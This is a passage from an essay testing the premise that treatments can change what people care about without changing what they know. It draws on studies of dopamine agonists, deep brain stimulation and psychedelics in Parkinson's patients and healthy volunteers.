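If Levy is right, a gambler's failure is partly one of belief, but this damages the second premise less than it seems to. Levy stresses that the addict learns nothing new when his judgement shifts, since he already knew what was attractive about the drug and how it would harm him. What changes is his belief about which option is best, and judgements of worth don't count as knowledge in the argument's sense. The premise would be in doubt if the shift also changed his factual beliefs, for example if the casino lights made him think he was likely to win. Levy's account makes this fairly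 easy to imagine, since people often adjust their beliefs about the facts to suit a decision.

### Patients who condemn what they are doing

The obvious objection to Levy is that some patients condemn the act while they are doing it. George kept gambling even though he knew he should stop. The patient who was distressed by his urge to kill cats seems unlikely ever to have judged killing them to be the best option. One of Tayim's patients, who spent up to six hours a day in bath houses, said he was always "asking myself why am I doing it".

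A milder case comes from *True vignettes* (Friedman, Akbar and colleagues, 2026), in which doctors recall memorable patients. A woman on a dopamine agonist had become fascinated by vacuum cleaners, an interest she found bizarre. She had bought several, with a sensible reason for each, and still went to look at them whenever she was in a department store. Her reasons fit Levy's account quite well, since each purchase may have seemed like a good idea at the time. But she also knew the interest itself was odd, and knowing this didn't make it go away.

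None of these reports settles whether patients disapproved of their behaviour at the time, because the patients gave them afterwards. Levy would expect a gambler to condemn his gambling in a doctor's office but to have approved of it an hour earlier, while he was playing. Friedman and colleagues also wrote their cases from memory, sometimes decades later. The reply to Levy would be much stronger if patients had said during the act that they ought to stop. The patients who resisted an urge to grasp during brain stimulation don't provide this evidence, because they didn't act against their judgement.

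Levy could also say that a gambler's judgement swings between one bet and the next. That is possible, but if it can swing in seconds, almost no report could count against his theory. In his own version, each judgement typically lasts for hours, which is easier to test. Researchers could ask patients at random moments during play how much they have lost, what they think their chances are, and whether they think, all things considered, that they should stop now. If a patient answered the first two correctly, said yes to the third and then placed another bet, that would be strong evidence against Levy and for the second premise. Jean-Michel gambled on his phone, so a study of patients like him could ask these questions on the phone they gamble on.

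## Damage to thinking that comes with the treatments

A gambler could answer all three of those questions correctly and still think less well than he did before treatment. Implanting electrodes injures some brain tissue, and a drug that acts throughout the striatum may disturb more than motivation. If the damage were large enough, or of the right kind, it might explain the new behaviour even if what the patient cares about hasn't changed.

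The damage could affect any of three abilities: storing facts, such as the odds in roulette; retrieving a fact and holding it in mind when it matters, which takes working memory; and using it in a decision before acting. Executive function is the term researchers use for the planning, switching and restraint that organise all three. Karim, who doesn't think of the cost once he sees the machines, has a problem with retrieval.

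### Finding words after surgery

The most consistent cognitive side effect of stimulating the subthalamic nucleus (STN) is a decline in verbal fluency. In a fluency test, patients usually have a minute to say as many words as they can that start with a given letter or belong to a category such as animals. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, a meta-analysis of long-term results from 28 studies with 1,378 patients, finds that category fluency fell by 0.48 standard deviations after STN surgery. Patients with stimulators also scored 0.49 standard deviations lower than patients without them.

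*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compared patients given deep brain stimulation with patients who took only drugs. The stimulation patients did worse by 0.84 standard deviations on letter fluency, 0.41 on category fluency and 0.31 on learning and memory. On other executive tests the difference was only 0.03, although the confidence interval ran from 0.43 worse to 0.38 better.

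The figure of 0.84 is probably too high. Only one of the six studies was randomised, and in another the operated patients had been ill for an average of 11.6 years, compared with 4.7 for the others. Wang and colleagues also seem to have compared the groups' scores after treatment rather than how much each group had changed. *Worsening of Verbal Fluency After Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Højlund, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) criticises an earlier meta-analysis for this. One of its examples is a study that Wang and colleagues also use. The groups in that study already differed noticeably before surgery, and the operated patients' letter fluency didn't change significantly afterwards.

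The loss of fluency seems real. Højlund and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which fluency fell more over six months in patients who had surgery than in those on medical treatment alone. In one of them, by Witt and colleagues, operated patients also did worse on a general test of cognition, but *Is Deep Brain Stimulation Associated With Detrimental Effects on Cognitive Functions* attributes this to the test's fluency questions. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Deep Brain Stimulation in Patients with Parkinson's* gives a smaller estimate of 0.27 standard deviations from 21 studies, so the average loss is probably between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

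Patients seem to have trouble finding words they still know. In *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease*, Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues (2026) tested 94 patients before STN surgery and about six months after it. The average number of words patients produced fell from 38.4 to 36.1. The researchers also counted clusters, which are runs of similar words such as "snail, snow", and switches from one cluster or word to the next. Clusters stayed the same size, but switches fell from 29.7 to 26.6. Cluster size probably depends on a patient's store of words, while switching probably depends on the ability to search it.

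About 24% of these patients declined by more than measurement error would normally explain, and 12% improved by more than that. Those who declined had started with higher scores than those who improved, so part of both changes may be extreme scores moving back towards the average. There was no unoperated group to check this against.

Ehlen, Krugel and colleagues (2013), in *Intact Lexicon Running Slowly*, came to a similar conclusion with a different task. Patients listened to pairs of words and pressed a button if the second was a real word. Those with stimulators responded more slowly than unoperated patients but about as accurately. Hearing a related word first helped them as much as it helped the others, so the connections between words seemed intact. However, the patients with stimulators had been ill for about three years longer. The unoperated patients also produced abnormally few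 words in a fluency test, so Parkinson's disease evidently impairs fluency even without surgery.

### The effect of the operation and the effect of the current

The best way to separate the effects of surgery from those of stimulation is to implant electrodes in all the patients and leave them off in some. *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 136 patients had the operation. Of these, 101 were randomly assigned to begin stimulation a week later and 35 to wait three months. The table gives average scores before surgery and three months after it. The fluency scores are adjusted for age, and a typical score is 10. The last row comes from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and ignore the word itself. A typical score on that task is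 50.

| Test | Current on | Current still off |
|---|---|---|
| Letter fluency | 10.6 to 9.1 | 10.5 to 9.6 |
| Category fluency | 10.6 to 8.7 | 10.2 to 8.8 |
| Fluency while switching categories | 10.4 to 9.2 | 11.4 to 9.5 |
| Stroop interference | 47.7 to 45.9 | 47.0 to 46.6 |

Both groups lost fluency, so the operation must cause much of the loss. Tröster and colleagues think the current adds to it, because letter fluency and Stroop scores fell significantly only in the group with the current on. This evidence is fairly weak, because the other group was about a third of the size, which makes an equal fall harder to detect, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups on these tests.

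Switching the stimulator off doesn't seem to restore verbal fluency. In *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal Fluency*, Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi (2019) tested 31 patients with the stimulator on and off on the same day and found no difference in how many words they produced or how quickly. But they waited only half an hour after switching it off. Højlund and colleagues recommend waiting at least 45 minutes and perhaps two hours, and point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

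The current may still contribute somewhat to the loss of fluency. Højlund and colleagues describe an experiment by Wojtecki and colleagues in which patients did better on fluency at 10 pulses a second than at the usual 130, though their movement got worse. *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease* (Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from slow stimulation. Smaller doses of dopamine drugs after surgery are a less likely cause, since two meta-analyses found no relation between the reduction in medication and the loss of fluency.

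If the operation causes most of the loss, poor fluency can't explain a discrepancy between the on and off states, because the injury is the same in both. Poor fluency could still distort how a doctor sees the patient. Meier and D'Sa suggest that it may also change patients' conversations with clinicians, and so the information patients get. A patient who struggles to phrase a question may know less about an operation because he never asked.

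One result in the Tröster trial looks more like a loss of stored knowledge. After a year, the patients' scores on a vocabulary test had fallen by about 0.28 standard deviations. But such tests usually require people to explain words aloud, so slower word-finding could lower the score. There was also no comparison group, because every patient was receiving stimulation by then. Memory for stories and pictures improved slightly over the same year.

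### Answering hard choices too fast

A patient can have the facts in mind and still act before using them. In Frank and colleagues' 2007 experiment, patients with the stimulator on made hard choices too fast. It is easy to choose between a picture that has been the correct choice 80% of the time and one that has been correct 20% of the time. If the second has been correct 75% of the time, people normally take longer to decide. Frank's explanation is that the cortex signals this conflict to the STN, which briefly holds back all responses while the preference for the better option strengthens, and that stimulation removes this delay.

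Unlike the loss of fluency, this haste comes from the current, so it could produce an on/off discrepancy without any change in what patients know or care about. But it probably explains only quick decisions. Meier and D'Sa's fictional cancer patient, Ruth, thinks about her operation over a whole consultation, so losing a brief delay shouldn't matter much. Haste should also make people more careless in general. It doesn't explain why someone would choose the same new pursuit week after week, unless that pursuit already had the strongest pull.

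Stimulation seems not to impair how patients handle a different kind of conflict. In the Stroop task, a person has to name the colour a word is printed in while the word itself spells a different colour. Atkinson-Clement and colleagues found that patients were about as fast and accurate on this task with the current on as with it off. Stimulation may therefore disturb choices between attractive options more than restraint in general, though 31 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect on either.

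Pennings and colleagues found that patients took longer on the hardest part of the Stroop task after surgery (130 seconds, up from 105). Patients also became slower at joining numbers and letters in alternating order, another common test of executive function. These changes were not significantly related to the loss of fluency, so the term "executive function" may cover several separate problems.

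### The overdose hypothesis

Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease may harm some kinds of thinking while they help others. According to the overdose hypothesis, this happens because a dose that suits the badly damaged upper (dorsal) striatum is too much for the healthier lower (ventral) part. Suppose each part works best with 100 units of dopamine activity, and the disease has left 30 in the dorsal striatum and 80 in the ventral striatum. A dose that adds 70 to both brings the dorsal striatum to 100 but pushes the ventral striatum to 150. Movement improves, and thinking that depends on the dorsal striatum may improve too. Learning that depends on the ventral striatum gets worse, because too much dopamine can impair it just as too little can.

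Scanferla and Djamshidian cite a study of brain tissue from Parkinson's patients that partly supports this. In patients who had had an impulse control disorder (ICD), the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, contained less of the abnormal protein that builds up in the disease. That suggests healthier tissue, which a normal dose could more easily overstimulate. It also had fewer D3 receptors, which is harder to interpret. Years of overstimulation could have reduced them, or these patients might have had fewer from the start.

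A study of young patients who had never taken dopamine drugs fits the hypothesis better. When they started on an agonist, they learned better from rewards and worse from punishments. An overdose of this sort would impair new learning more than existing knowledge. A man who learned the odds of roulette at thirty could still recite them, but he might be slow to learn that a new phone game is losing him money. However, the young patients had no addictive behaviours, so poor learning from punishment isn't enough to cause an ICD.

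### Executive tests in patients with and without ICDs

If poor thinking caused ICDs, patients who have them should do worse on cognitive tests than other Parkinson's patients. On short general tests, according to Scanferla and Djamshidian, they usually don't. More detailed tests give conflicting results:

- **Working memory:** One study found it weaker in patients with ICDs than in other patients, and another found it weak in both groups. When researchers followed patients for three and a half years, those with ICDs declined more slowly.
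- **Flexibility:** In one study, patients with ICDs performed normally on tests of fluency and switching while patients without ICDs were impaired. Another found less flexibility and poorer abstract reasoning in patients with ICDs.
- **Gathering information:** People drew beads to work out which of two cups they came from, and each extra bead had a cost. Parkinson's patients drew fewer than healthy people and made more illogical choices, whether or not they had an ICD.

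Hlavatá and colleagues, who found no clear problem with restraint in their 15 patients with ICDs, also tested other abilities. These patients scored 14.5 on a test of working memory (repeating strings of digits), compared with 14.2 for patients without ICDs and 14.7 for healthy people. The three groups needed a similar number of moves on a planning puzzle. The patients with ICDs took about 50% longer than the other patients to start moving, but the difference wasn't quite significant (P = 0.065), and a longer pause doesn't suggest recklessness.

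The patients' younger age probably helped their scores. Hlavatá and colleagues also excluded anyone with a cognitive deficit, so we can't use their results to estimate how often ICDs and poor thinking occur together. But the results do show that ICDs can occur without poor thinking, since all 15 patients had severe behavioural problems and none scored below 28 out of 30 on a standard screening test.

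### Whether the losses explain the new behaviour

The measured losses in thinking can't be compared directly with the changes in behaviour. The losses look small, since an average patient in Pennings's study found about two fewer words out of 38, whereas some patients on dopamine agonists lost their savings. But a small impairment might have large consequences, depending on which ability it affects. It is more useful to ask whether the patients who think worst are also the ones whose motives change most.

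Changes in what patients want mostly don't seem to result from damage to their thinking. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that impulse control disorders were about as common and as severe in patients with normal cognition as in those with mild impairment or dementia. Thinking can also decline without an overall change in motivation. In the Tröster trial, 31% of patients had lost more than one standard deviation of letter fluency after a year, yet average ratings of apathy and disinhibition were no worse than before surgery. Those ratings might miss one new obsession in an otherwise unchanged person, but they would probably detect a severe, general loss of drive or restraint.

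Poor thinking may still contribute in some patients. Among those with mild cognitive impairment, ICDs were associated with attention problems, and someone who can't focus on his losses may find it easier to keep betting. Executive problems can also affect insight. In *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, patients with weaker executive control were more likely to underestimate their own apathy. Cases like these are poor evidence for the argument, because a change in what patients know might partly explain why they care about different things.

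### Rewording the second premise

Read literally, "the treatment left what the person knows intact" promises too much. Many patients find words more slowly after surgery, and some learn less from bad outcomes on a dopamine agonist. "Intact" also can't mean "as good as a healthy person's", because the disease had already affected many patients' thinking before treatment. A more defensible version would be:

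*In some patients, the treatment did not take away the facts about what they were doing and what it would cost. They could still bring those facts to mind when they chose, and any other harm to their thinking does not explain the change in what they cared about.*

This version allows for a patient who names fewer animals in a minute, as long as he still knows that he is losing €300 a week. It excludes someone like Karim and anyone whose new pursuit depends on a false belief about the odds. It also makes the premise harder to establish, since researchers would have to test the same patient for knowledge of the relevant facts and for other cognitive losses.

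The first part is very likely true of some patients, such as those in Tayim's interviews who could describe both the behaviour and the harm. The last part is plausible because ICDs and poor test scores often occur separately. The least certain part is whether patients can recall the facts when they choose, because they took these tests in clinics, where they had no opportunity to gamble.

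## Psychedelics and joint changes in belief and value

Unlike dopamine agonists, psychedelics may change what people believe and what they value at the same time. The best known are LSD, psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) and ayahuasca (an Amazonian brew). *Navigating groundlessness*, a 2025 study, reports interviews with 26 people whose psychedelic experiences had left them badly shaken. One of them, Adrienne, was an atheist and a dominatrix when the Covid pandemic began. By the end of the pandemic, after an extremely difficult trip, she had taken vows to become a Buddhist nun. Eight of the 26 had moved from a materialist, atheist outlook to a spiritual one.

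Paul, the invented gambler who is ashamed of his urge, can crave slot machines without any change in his beliefs about the world. Adrienne presumably became a nun partly because of what she had come to believe. If so, her values changed along with her beliefs, and her case doesn't support the argument that what people care about can change without a change in what they know.

### How REBUS explains a change of belief

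*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposes a model of how psychedelics loosen beliefs (REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). Like Levy's account of addiction, it starts from the theory that the brain works by making predictions. In this theory, the brain's model of the world has many levels, and the highest contain very general assumptions, including a person's beliefs about their own character and views.

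A belief that someone holds before new evidence arrives is called a prior. How far the evidence moves it depends on the precision, or weight, of each. Statistically, precision is one divided by the variance, and Carhart-Harris and Friston compare it to how confident a person feels. In the simplest case, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (prior weight × prior + evidence weight × evidence) / (prior weight + evidence weight)

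Suppose a depressed man rates how much his friends like him at 0 out of 10, then spends a warm evening with them that suggests a rating of 10. If his prior belief has a weight of 9 and the new evidence a weight of 1, his estimate rises only to (9 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 1. If a drug lowers the weight of his prior to 1, the same evening raises it to (1 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 2 = 5.

The change could outlast the drug. If 5 becomes his new prior and its weight returns to 9, a later evening that suggests 0 will bring him down only to 4.5. Carhart-Harris and Friston compare this to heating a metal so that its structure can change, then letting it cool and set.

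Psychedelics activate the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A, which is especially common in the parts of the cortex that handle abstract information. According to REBUS, this makes the cells that encode high-level priors more sensitive to signals from lower levels, which lowers the priors' weight. This is a change in gain, but it affects beliefs rather than motives.

The formula doesn't require the evidence to be reliable. The evidence could be a friend's kindness, a childhood memory or a hallucination, and Carhart-Harris and Friston include paranoid and delusional thinking among the effects they want to explain. The model also doesn't predict which new beliefs people will form.

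Direct evidence for REBUS is limited. A preliminary test by Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, found that people were less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves after psilocybin. That fits the model, but people might also lose confidence in such beliefs just because they feel better. REBUS also has at least two prominent rivals, according to the review *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*.

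### Beliefs about minds and the universe

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, recruited people who were planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony and asked them, before and after it, how strongly they agreed with various statements, for example that mind is a fundamental quality of all things. Nine of the statements formed a scale of how strongly someone rejected physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical. Four weeks after the ceremony, people had moved away from physicalism by 0.33 standard deviations, and after six months by 0.46. First-time users had moved by 0.73 after six months. Of the 866 people who completed the survey, these comparisons covered only 122, including 53 first-time users.

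The team also gave a shorter questionnaire to 59 patients in a trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Patients moved away from physicalism by 0.45 standard deviations on psilocybin and 0.2 on escitalopram. The difference between the groups had a P value of 0.041 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

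A larger study found much less change. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, followed people who were already planning to take psilocybin. The recruitment advertisements didn't mention beliefs, so they were less likely to attract people hoping for a spiritual conversion. The table gives average agreement on a scale from −3 to +3, except in the last row, which gives percentages.

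| Belief | Before | 2–3 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Some insects can have conscious experience | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plants can have conscious experience | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| The universe is conscious | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Only the physical is real (materialism) | −1.07 | −1.05 |
| Mind and matter are separate (dualism) | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| Share who call themselves non-believers | 24.4% | 25.4% |

People became more inclined to see minds in other living things, but their general views about mind and matter and their religious identity barely changed. The figures on insects, plants and the universe come from 255 people and the rest from more than 600. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may come from answering the same questions repeatedly or thinking about them in between.

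The two studies may disagree partly because of who took part. Everyone in Timmermann's survey planned to attend a ceremony or another guided experience, whereas only 2 to 4% of Nayak's sample took psilocybin in a ceremony. Most of Nayak's sample had also taken psychedelics before and might already have changed their minds. First-time users did become less materialist, by 0.27 standard deviations. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the same people also moved slightly towards atheism, which doesn't suggest a spiritual conversion.

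The questionnaires are another problem. Timmermann's scale counts panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, as a move away from physicalism. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* points out that some philosophers regard panpsychism as a form of physicalism. Someone who came to believe that rocks have minds could therefore score as less physicalist without believing in anything non-physical.

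Retrospective surveys report much bigger changes. In Nayak and Griffiths (2022), *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, 33% of respondents said they had believed insects were conscious before their experience, and 57% said they believed it afterwards. But all 1,606 respondents had reported a psychedelic experience that changed their beliefs. Nayak and colleagues describe another retrospective survey in which the share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%, but its organisers had advertised it as a survey about belief change.

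Memory may also exaggerate the change. Nayak and colleagues compared their ratings with those from the earlier work. The "after" ratings were similar, but the "before" ratings were lower when people gave them from memory than when they gave them before taking the drug. Either the two samples differed or people looking back underestimated how much they had already believed.

### Nature, politics and personal values

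Feeling closer to nature is probably the most studied value-like change. In *From egoism to ecoism* (2019), an online study of 654 people who were planning to take a psychedelic, average scores for "nature relatedness" were higher two weeks, four weeks and two years after the experience. The increase depended on how far people had lost their sense of being a separate self and how much they felt that natural surroundings had influenced the trip. Psychedelic Health (2024) reports a similar increase among 43 people who attended ayahuasca retreats. But traditional ayahuasca practice is closely tied to nature, so the retreats could have caused some of the increase even without the drug.

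Early evidence suggested that psilocybin might change political attitudes. A small 2018 study found that depressed patients became less authoritarian after taking it, but the study had no randomised comparison group. One of its researchers said at the time, in Imperial College London's *Study hints magic mushrooms can alter how you feel about nature*, that they couldn't make any claims about political views.

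In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) then looked for the same effect in three further studies and didn't find it. They asked people to rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the statements was that schools should teach children to obey authority.

- Among people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, the average was 1.87 before and 1.79 two weeks later (269 people).
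- Among 28 healthy volunteers, it was 2.09 before a full dose of psilocybin and 1.96 four weeks after it.
- In a randomised trial, it went from 2.24 to 2.21 on psilocybin and from 2.18 to 2.12 on escitalopram.

None of these changes was significant, but the scores were already too low to fall much, and 28 volunteers are too few to rule out a modest effect. Timmermann and colleagues found a shift away from physicalism among the patients in the randomised trial. If that shift was real, these patients' beliefs about the universe changed with no significant difference in their attitudes to authority. That isn't very surprising, since few people base their attitudes to authority on metaphysics.

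*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether psychedelics change personal values. It uses data from a trial that randomly assigned 89 healthy people to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. Eight and 85 days later, people rated how much their values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). At day 85, the average change they reported in concern for others was +0.53 on the lower dose, +0.66 on the higher dose and +0.15 on placebo. People given psilocybin also reported larger increases in self-acceptance and appreciation of life.

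These are people's own estimates of how much they changed, because the trial didn't measure the same values beforehand. It did measure empathy and social responsibility before and after, and found no difference between the groups. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues admit that this casts doubt on the questionnaire that did show a change. People may have cared more about others in a way the empathy scale missed, but it seems at least as likely that they had a memorable day and felt it must have changed them.

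### Expectation and setting

Double-blind trials of psychedelics are hard to keep blind because participants who hallucinate can be fairly sure they didn't get an inert placebo. If they also expect psychedelics to make people kinder, they may report that they have become kinder. An active placebo, which has noticeable effects of its own, can partly solve this problem. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports a trial in which psilocybin did no better than an active placebo on the main measure of depression after six weeks. The trial wasn't about values, but studies of values need the same kind of control.

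The people around someone on a psychedelic may influence what that person comes to believe. Timmermann and colleagues found that people who felt emotionally in step with others at the ceremony moved further from physicalism, and that this effect depended on how inclined they were to conform to their peers. REBUS could explain this, because if a person's own priors carry less weight, other people's opinions carry relatively more. The drug may therefore make someone easier to persuade of what the people around them believe.

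The evidence conflicts on whether the physical setting matters. In *Psilocybin's effect on human brain synaptic plasticity*, a 2026 study of 15 healthy people, those who took psilocybin in a comfortable room had more intense mystical experiences and longer-lasting benefits than those who took it inside a brain scanner. But *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, a placebo-controlled study from 2025, found that the lasting effects people reported didn't depend on the setting. We can't tell from either result whether a Buddhist retreat and a hospital would produce the same values.

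Psychedelics probably make some people more inclined to see minds in other creatures and to feel close to nature. The evidence that they change people's wider philosophy or politics is weak, although a few people, such as Adrienne, do change dramatically.

### What a joint change would mean

Suppose Nora takes mushrooms, comes to think that ants can feel, and stops putting down ant poison. There are at least three ways to understand what happened to her.

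Nora's new belief may have changed what she cares about. She may always have wanted to avoid hurting anything that can feel, and now she believes ants can feel. *From Science to Pleasure*, a Finnish interview study, cites work that gives a similar explanation for people's greener behaviour, which is that they treat nature better because they come to see themselves as part of it. If this is right, Nora is a bad example for the argument. Whether ants suffer is a fact about the consequences of what she does, so her beliefs about those consequences changed, and the second premise fails. The conclusion could still be true of some other patient.

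Alternatively, one experience may have changed both belief and value. *Psychedelic unselfing*, a review of how values change after psychedelics, links several of these changes to people becoming less absorbed in themselves. While the drug was working, Nora may have lost the sense of being separate from the world, making ants seem more like her and a spotless kitchen less important. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found that blissful feelings of unity during the session statistically explained part of the reported change in values, which fits this account. If belief and value are separate effects of the same experience, some people should show one without the other. Anyone whose values changed while the relevant beliefs stayed the same would support the argument, but these studies haven't identified such people. The change in value could also have caused the change in belief, since a woman who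 has grown fond of ants may be more willing to believe that they feel.

Belief and value may also not be distinct at this level. A patient quoted in *Catalysing transformational change through compound nature connectedness interventions* said, "Before I enjoyed nature, now I feel part of it." He presumably already knew that humans are animals, so he hadn't learned a new fact, but he was reporting more than a new preference. Some of the high-level priors in REBUS also combine belief and value. "I am someone who puts my family first" is both a description and a commitment, and loosening it would loosen both. This would fit the third premise, that knowledge and motives arise from shared parts. But it would limit the argument to urges and simple preferences, because for a person's whole outlook we couldn't ask whether what they care about had changed while what they know stayed the same.

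Psychedelics also reveal a gap in the second premise. Suppose a man takes one, becomes convinced that this life is only a preparation for the next, and loses interest in his career. He still knows his salary, what he does all day and what will happen if he stops. Under the premise, his knowledge could still count as intact, even though a new belief explains why he stopped caring. The premise should also require that no other change of belief explains the change in what he cares about.

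Researchers could ask Nora whether she would still spare the ants if she became convinced that they felt nothing. If she said no, she probably spares them because she believes they can feel. If she said yes, she would seem to care about them whatever they feel. She might instead say that she can no longer imagine them as feeling nothing, which would suggest that her belief and her concern have become hard to separate.

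## What happens when the drug or the stimulation is stopped

Doctors can take a gambler off his dopamine agonist, or switch off a stimulator, and see what the patient wants then, though they can't undo what Nora came to believe on mushrooms. Comparing the same person with and without the treatment removes most of the differences between patients, such as genes and temperament. It is the closest ordinary medicine comes to a controlled experiment on what a person cares about.

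Stopping the drug doesn't cleanly isolate its effect, because other things change too. The doctor usually also explains the side effect, and a relative may take charge of the patient's bank card the same week. The patient knows that he has stopped, often because his movement gets worse. He also remembers what he did and what he lost as a result, which he couldn't have known when he started the drug.

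### How often the behaviour stops

Most patients improve when they stop taking the agonist or take much less of it. Mamikonyan and colleagues studied patients who replaced some or all of their agonist with levodopa, and reached 15 of them again an average of more than two years later. Twelve had stopped the agonist or cut the dose sharply, and ten of those 12 no longer had an impulse control disorder (ICD).

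This figure needs a comparison, because ICDs also come and go in patients who stay on their drugs. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* reports second interviews with 28 patients who had impulsive behaviours, typically about 16 months after the first. Fourteen had improved, six were about the same and eight were worse. Only one of the 23 taking an agonist had stopped it completely in between, though others may have cut their dose. Mamikonyan's 10 out of 12 is still better than 14 out of 28, especially since those ten had lost the disorder altogether, not just improved. But both studies are tiny, and some of Mamikonyan's patients would probably have recovered anyway.

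Tolosa and colleagues found that most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking an agonist than among people still taking one. This is mild evidence of recovery. It may be stronger evidence than it looks, because people often stop the drug when they develop an ICD, so the former users were probably more likely than the current users to have had one at some point.

The speed of recovery varies a lot. George's longing to gamble went away within two days. In Corvol's five-year study, ICDs faded gradually after patients stopped their agonists, and *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil* cites follow-up work in which patients got varying degrees of relief. An urge that goes away in two days probably depended on having the drug in the body, while one that takes months to fade may depend partly on what the patient learned while taking it.

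### Withdrawal

Stopping the drug can also put patients into a new state instead of returning them to the old one. *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson disease* first defined this problem in 2010, as a severe cluster of physical and psychological symptoms that appears as the dose falls and that levodopa doesn't relieve. In *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome*, Nirenberg (2013) lists symptoms including panic attacks, depression, fatigue, pain and craving for the drug. The craving is surprising, because people rarely take these drugs compulsively while they have them. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms*, Nirenberg compares the syndrome to cocaine withdrawal, saying that dopamine agonists and cocaine both stimulate the brain's reward pathways.

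Pondal, Marras and colleagues (2012), in *Clinical features of dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in a movement disorders clinic*, examined the records of 84 patients who had stopped a dopamine agonist or tried to. Thirteen had the withdrawal syndrome. Of these, eight (61%) recovered within six months, three (23%) took more than a year and two (15%) couldn't give up the drug. German neurologists quote these percentages, which are based on only 13 patients, in their guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*.

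Nirenberg reports that virtually everyone with dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome has had an impulse control disorder (ICD). If so, patients with ICDs, whose recovery would tell us most, are also the most likely to be ill from withdrawal. Paolo, Pau and colleagues found a weaker link. Ten of their 111 patients developed the syndrome, and only four of the ten had had an ICD. Dose mattered more, since affected patients had been taking more than twice as much agonist on average as the others.

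Withdrawal can change what someone pursues. *Case Report* describes a man with restless legs who, while coming off rotigotine in 2024, repeatedly and impulsively tried to contact someone with whom he had lost a close relationship. He later attributed this to withdrawal and poor impulse control rather than deliberate intent. He returned to his usual self only gradually, from early 2025. Comparing his behavior on the drug with his behavior during withdrawal would not have shown what he was like before treatment, because both states were drug-related.

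The German guideline recommends cutting the dose in steps, for example by 0.375 mg of pramipexole a day, although nobody has shown that going slowly prevents the syndrome. If a patient has to restart, the guideline suggests looking for a dose high enough to relieve withdrawal but too low to bring back the ICD. Patients may also want the drug back for reasons unrelated to gambling. The patient Lu and colleagues describe stopped taking piribedil, another agonist, and their tremor and unsteady walk returned.

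### Lowering the dose with the help of surgery

Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus (STN) lets many patients take less medication. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) analysed a trial that randomly assigned people with early movement complications to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. Over two years, average drug doses fell by 39% in the stimulation group and rose by 21% in the drugs-only group. According to Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen*, the behavioural side effects of medication improved in patients who had stimulation.

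This counts against the idea that STN stimulation usually makes ICDs worse. It doesn't show that the lower dose caused the improvement, because patients had also started stimulation and knew which treatment they were getting. Some patients also develop new problems after surgery. The review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists hypersexuality among the more common ones, but reports that impulsivity improved in some studies.

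### The patient who chose to be manic

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands who had had electrodes in his STN for three years. He went into hospital with mania that a mood stabiliser didn't control. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and was deeply in debt, and his doctors judged him incompetent to make decisions.

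When they adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that some settings in between had once worked. As the disease progressed, the range of settings that let him move without losing restraint narrowed until there were none.

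He could therefore live without stimulation in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or with it in a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and do most things for himself. After a thorough ethical review, his doctors let him decide while the stimulation was off and he was competent. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

The case is good evidence that the current maintained his mania, because adjusting the current ended it. But the case doesn't support the second premise, because his insight came back only when his mood returned to normal.

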